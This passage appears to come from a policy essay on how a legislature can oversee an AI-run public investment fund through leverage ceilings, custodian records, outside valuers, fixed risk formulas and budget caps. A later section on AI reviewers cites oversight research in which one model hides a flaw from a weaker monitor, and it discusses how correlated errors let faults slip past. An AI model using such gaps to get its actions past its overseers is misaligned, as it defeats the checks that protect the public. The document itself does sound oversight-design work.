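On the other hand, a giant fund without debt would never face a margin call, so it would be less likely to collapse in a week. But its mistakes would probably take much longer to discover. With no lenders to demand their money back and few possible buyers for its holdings, the fund could report a bad investment at full value for decades.

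## Controls for a portfolio the legislature cannot audit

A legislature that cannot follow an AI system's investment decisions can still limit how much the fund borrows, choose who values its holdings, and decide how much of the budget may depend on them. With the controls best suited to this job, a layperson who does not understand the portfolio can establish a breach from records that the manager does not keep. A rule that the fund may not owe more than a quarter of its own money meets this standard, because a clerk can check it against a bank statement. A $2 billion limit on the fund's value at risk does not, because the clerk would have to trust whoever runs the model.

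Someone with financial knowledge still has to choose the limits. But legislators can take months over that choice, with advisers and public hearings, whereas a breach may come in the middle of a panic.

### Custody, valuation and a ceiling on leverage

A custodian is a bank that holds a fund's securities and cash and records every transfer. If the legislature appoints the custodian and gets its reports directly, anyone can calculate the fund's leverage by dividing its assets by its own money. Derivatives need an extra rule, because they may not appear in custody records until money changes hands. The law could make a derivative void unless the counterparty has registered it with the custodian, which would count it at face value. Banks lost money on void swaps with Hammersmith and Fulham council, so they would have a strong reason to register.

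Orange County's leverage of 2.7 to 1 would have exceeded a limit of 1.5 to 1. Its supervisors knew that Robert Citron borrowed heavily, but no rule set a maximum. But counting only the borrowing would have missed the extra leverage in his inverse floaters, so the law also needs a list of permitted assets, which will exclude some good investments.

The ceiling costs money in ordinary years. If assets earn 6 percent and loans cost 4 percent, a fund with leverage of 2 earns 8 percent on its own money, while a fund held to 1.25 earns 6.5 percent. On $200 billion, the difference is $3 billion a year. Counting derivatives at face value also penalises a fund that uses them to reduce its risk.

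An outside valuer, also chosen by the legislature, should price the holdings. JPMorgan's traders hid losses by choosing favourable prices for their own contracts. Outside valuation works well for shares that trade every day, but the valuer can offer only an opinion on the value of a private loan or an unlisted company. The legislature may therefore want to cap the fund's holdings of such assets, even though this would mean giving up some return.

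### Formulas and deadlines that the manager cannot change

JPMorgan got back under its VaR limit by changing the model, and Silicon Valley Bank ended a breach of its risk limit by assuming that deposits would stay longer. If the law fixes the formula for measuring risk, the manager can end a breach only by changing the portfolio.

A fixed formula can become outdated, and JPMorgan's risk officer had a fair complaint about one of the bank's formulas. The legislature can allow for this by considering changes only when the fund is within its limits and keeping the old formula in force for six months after approving a new one. The drawback is that the fund may have to follow a formula that everyone agrees is wrong during those months.

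Escalation should follow a fixed rule too. The custodian, rather than the manager, would notify a named committee of any breach the same day, and a deadline for ending the breach would start to run. Credit Suisse's committee discussed Archegos's breaches without setting such a deadline, and JPMorgan's regulator received breach notices that nobody followed up. The rule therefore needs a consequence that takes effect if nobody acts, such as a ban on new borrowing until the breach ends. Publishing the notice puts pressure on the committee, but it also lets other traders sell before the fund does. Delaying publication by a few weeks would reduce that problem.

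### A budget cap and a standing reviewer

A cap on how much of the budget may come from the fund's returns restrains the legislators themselves. Orange County's supervisors relied on investment income for 35 percent of the money they could freely spend, which gave them a strong reason not to ask about risk. With a cap of 10 percent, legislators would find it much easier to hear bad news about the fund. However, the cap keeps some returns in the fund that schools and hospitals could use. The legislature can also repeal the cap, and will be most tempted to do so after several good years.

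A standing reviewer is a permanent office with its own experts and copy of the fund's data. The Congressional Oversight Panel had to value the American bank rescue mainly from public figures, and the professors who reviewed Norway's fund found its hidden risks only after the losses. A standing reviewer could avoid both problems, though Orange County's permanent oversight committee did not prevent another round of risky investments.

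Legislators have to trust a reviewer's judgment, so this control does not pass the layperson's test. It is still worth having because a reviewer can find a danger that the people who wrote the limits did not foresee. A review office costing $20 million a year would use 0.01 percent of a $200 billion fund annually.

### Simple and complex measures before the 2008 crisis

A leverage ceiling treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. The risk-weighted capital ratio, which bank regulators relied on before 2008, distinguishes them, but it can make a heavily leveraged bank look well capitalized. It divides a bank's capital (its own money) by its assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight for its riskiness. A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of AAA mortgage securities, weighted at 20 percent, has a risk-weighted ratio of 20 percent (4 ÷ 20). Its leverage ratio, which ignores the weights,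 is only 4 percent (4 ÷ 100), which means leverage of 25 to 1.

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted capital ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but the risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly. A minimum leverage ratio of about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, while guarding against failure would have taken more than 7 percent.

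The result was reversed among 8,500 American banks with insured deposits, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure among these banks, and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to weigh. Another possible explanation is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

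Haldane and Madouros also tested a model that combined several indicators of a bank's health. When they fitted it to 100 of the American banks, it predicted failures among the others worse than giving every bank the same odds of failure. Even when fitted to 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquid assets. A model with many numbers to estimate can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and serious crises are rare enough that samples are usually small.

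Later work at the Bank of England supports using a few simple measures together. *The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) studied large banks from around the world before the crisis. In its 2006 data, which covered 76 banks, the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure. Regulators using that ratio alone would have needed a minimum of 5 percent to catch 85 percent of the failures. If they had also used a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding, a minimum leverage ratio of 4.15 percent would have been enough, with fewer false alarms. *Taking uncertainty seriously*, another Bank of England paper, found that a decision tree could predict failures about as well as standard statistical methods. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, so a legislator can follow it.

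These studies are not fully independent, since they cover the same crisis and the 2012 speech drew on early research by one of the 2021 authors. The evidence is also about which banks fail, and is of little use for judging when a crisis will come. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) examined 17 countries from 1870 to 2013 and found that the ratio of capital to assets did not help predict financial crises. A leverage ceiling limits the damage from a crash but does not give warning of one.

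The main objection to simple rules is that people game them. Buckmann and colleagues found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators already limited leverage, while the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. This fits Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, although the regions may have differed in other ways. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) estimated that banks bound by a leverage rule took somewhat more risk, but that their extra capital more than made up for it.

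That is reassuring about banks, but an AI system that searches millions of possible trades could find many more ways around a rule than bankers did. The legislature should therefore use several limits and expect to revise its list of permitted assets.

### A second AI system as reviewer

A legislature could also have another AI system check the manager's decisions. This reviewer could read every trade on the day it happened, which no committee could do. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which AI critics caught more bugs in code than unaided people did, though they also reported bugs that did not exist. Even repeating a review with the same model can help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of such reviews overlapped by 52.2 percent, so nearly half of the problems found by a typical pair appeared in only one review.

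How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10 percent and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

share both miss = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between AI models' errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two reviewers each missed 10 percent of faults and their errors had that correlation, both would miss about 45 of every 1,000 faults, compared with 10 if their errors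 were independent.

Kohli calculates that the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and that adding more similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. People often disagree on these questions too, so the correlation might be lower for a clear-cut fault.

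Models probably make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text, using similar methods. Buying the reviewer from another company therefore helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten AI judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, the instructions or the training run did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

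Forecasting is more like investing than judging sentences is, and the correlation was higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were old, but if accuracy does increase correlation, newer models won't necessarily be more independent.

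A majority vote among AI reviewers is not a sufficient control. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This suggests that a person should investigate any reviewer's objection, even if the other reviewers disagree.

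That approach can overload staff with false objections. If a fund makes 1,000 sound decisions a day and two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 5 percent of them, staff will have to investigate about 98 objections every day. Current models may do much worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review each other's computer programs. The lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the faulty programs, and the strict reviewers rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones.

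A reviewer may also be weaker than the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using games in which one model tried to get something past another, for example by hiding a flaw in a program. They estimated that with a large gap in ability, oversight would succeed about half the time in a debate, where two models argue before a weaker judge, but only about a tenth of the time in three other games. They concluded that reviewers should look for tasks that favour the reviewer.

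Comparing records is one such task. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how random checks can give a weak verifier a known chance of catching a false claim, however clever the system that makes it. Suppose the manager submits a list of holdings and a clerk compares 60 random entries with the custodian's records. If 5 percent of the entries are false, the clerk has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But if the clerk wrongly fails a correct entry 1 percent of the time, a completely accurate list has a 45 percent chance of failing at least one check. Someone should therefore repeat a failed check before anyone treats it as a breach.

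### One bad quarter

Suppose a country's AI-run fund has $200 billion of its own money and $40 billion of debt. It holds $160 billion of shares, $50 billion of government bonds and $30 billion of private loans. Over three months the shares fall 25 percent. The system still values the private loans at $30 billion, but the outside valuer puts them at $26 billion. By the valuer's figures, the fund now has $196 billion of assets and $156 billion of its own money.

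| Control | Start | End | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage of at most 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.26 | Yes |
| System's value for the loans within 5% of the valuer's | Same value | 15% higher | Yes |
| Fixed crash test (shares fall 50%, loans 30%) costs at most half the fund's own money | 44.5% | 43.5% | No |
| No company above 3% of assets | 2% | 2% | No |
| At most 10% of the budget from the fund | 10% | 10% | No |

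Leverage breaches the limit only under the outside valuation. On the system's own figures, it would be exactly 1.25, which is within the limit. The crash test looks slightly better than before because the fund has fewer shares that could lose value. The budget cap does not stop the loss, but even if the fund paid nothing next year, the government would have to replace only a tenth of its budget.

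None of the limits detected the main problem, which was that the system had bought shares in 80 companies that all depended on the same few customers. Each holding was small, and official statistics put the companies in six different industries. The AI reviewer had approved the purchases because it had learned from the same price history as the system, and in that history those customers had always paid. The standing reviewer found the connection a month later, when it asked why the fund had done so much worse than the stock market, which had fallen only 12 percent.

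Meanwhile, the custodian has notified the committee, and the fund may not borrow more until the breach ends. It has 90 days to bring its leverage back to 1.25, which it can do by selling $1 billion of government bonds and repaying debt. Two years later the borrowers repay all the private loans in full. The valuer was wrong and the breach was a false alarm, but it cost the fund very little.

A stricter rule would have made the same false alarm expensive. To return to leverage of 1.20 within a month by selling shares, the fund would have to sell about $8.8 billion worth. If those sales pushed prices down by 4 percent, its remaining $111 billion of shares would lose $4.4 billion. Its leverage would still be about 1.21, so it would have to sell again. If only one alarm in five were real, the fund would lose about $22 billion through forced sales for each real danger it caught, although some of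 that loss might reverse when prices recovered.

Banks can raise new capital instead of selling assets, but they seldom do. *The economic effects of changes to bank capital regulation* (D'Amario, De-Ramon and Francis, 2026) found that British banks responded to higher requirements mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets. A public fund has no shareholders to ask for money, so a strict limit would put even more pressure on it to sell.

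A large fund should therefore have alarms that go off easily but at first trigger only mild measures, such as a borrowing freeze and an investigation. Delaying stronger action is safe only if the ceiling on borrowing is low. At the end of the bad quarter, the fund's assets would have to fall by another 80 percent to wipe out its own money, and its government bonds would cover the whole debt if lenders refused to renew it. At Long-Term Capital Management's leverage of 54 to 1, a fall of 2 percent would have wiped out the firm's own money.
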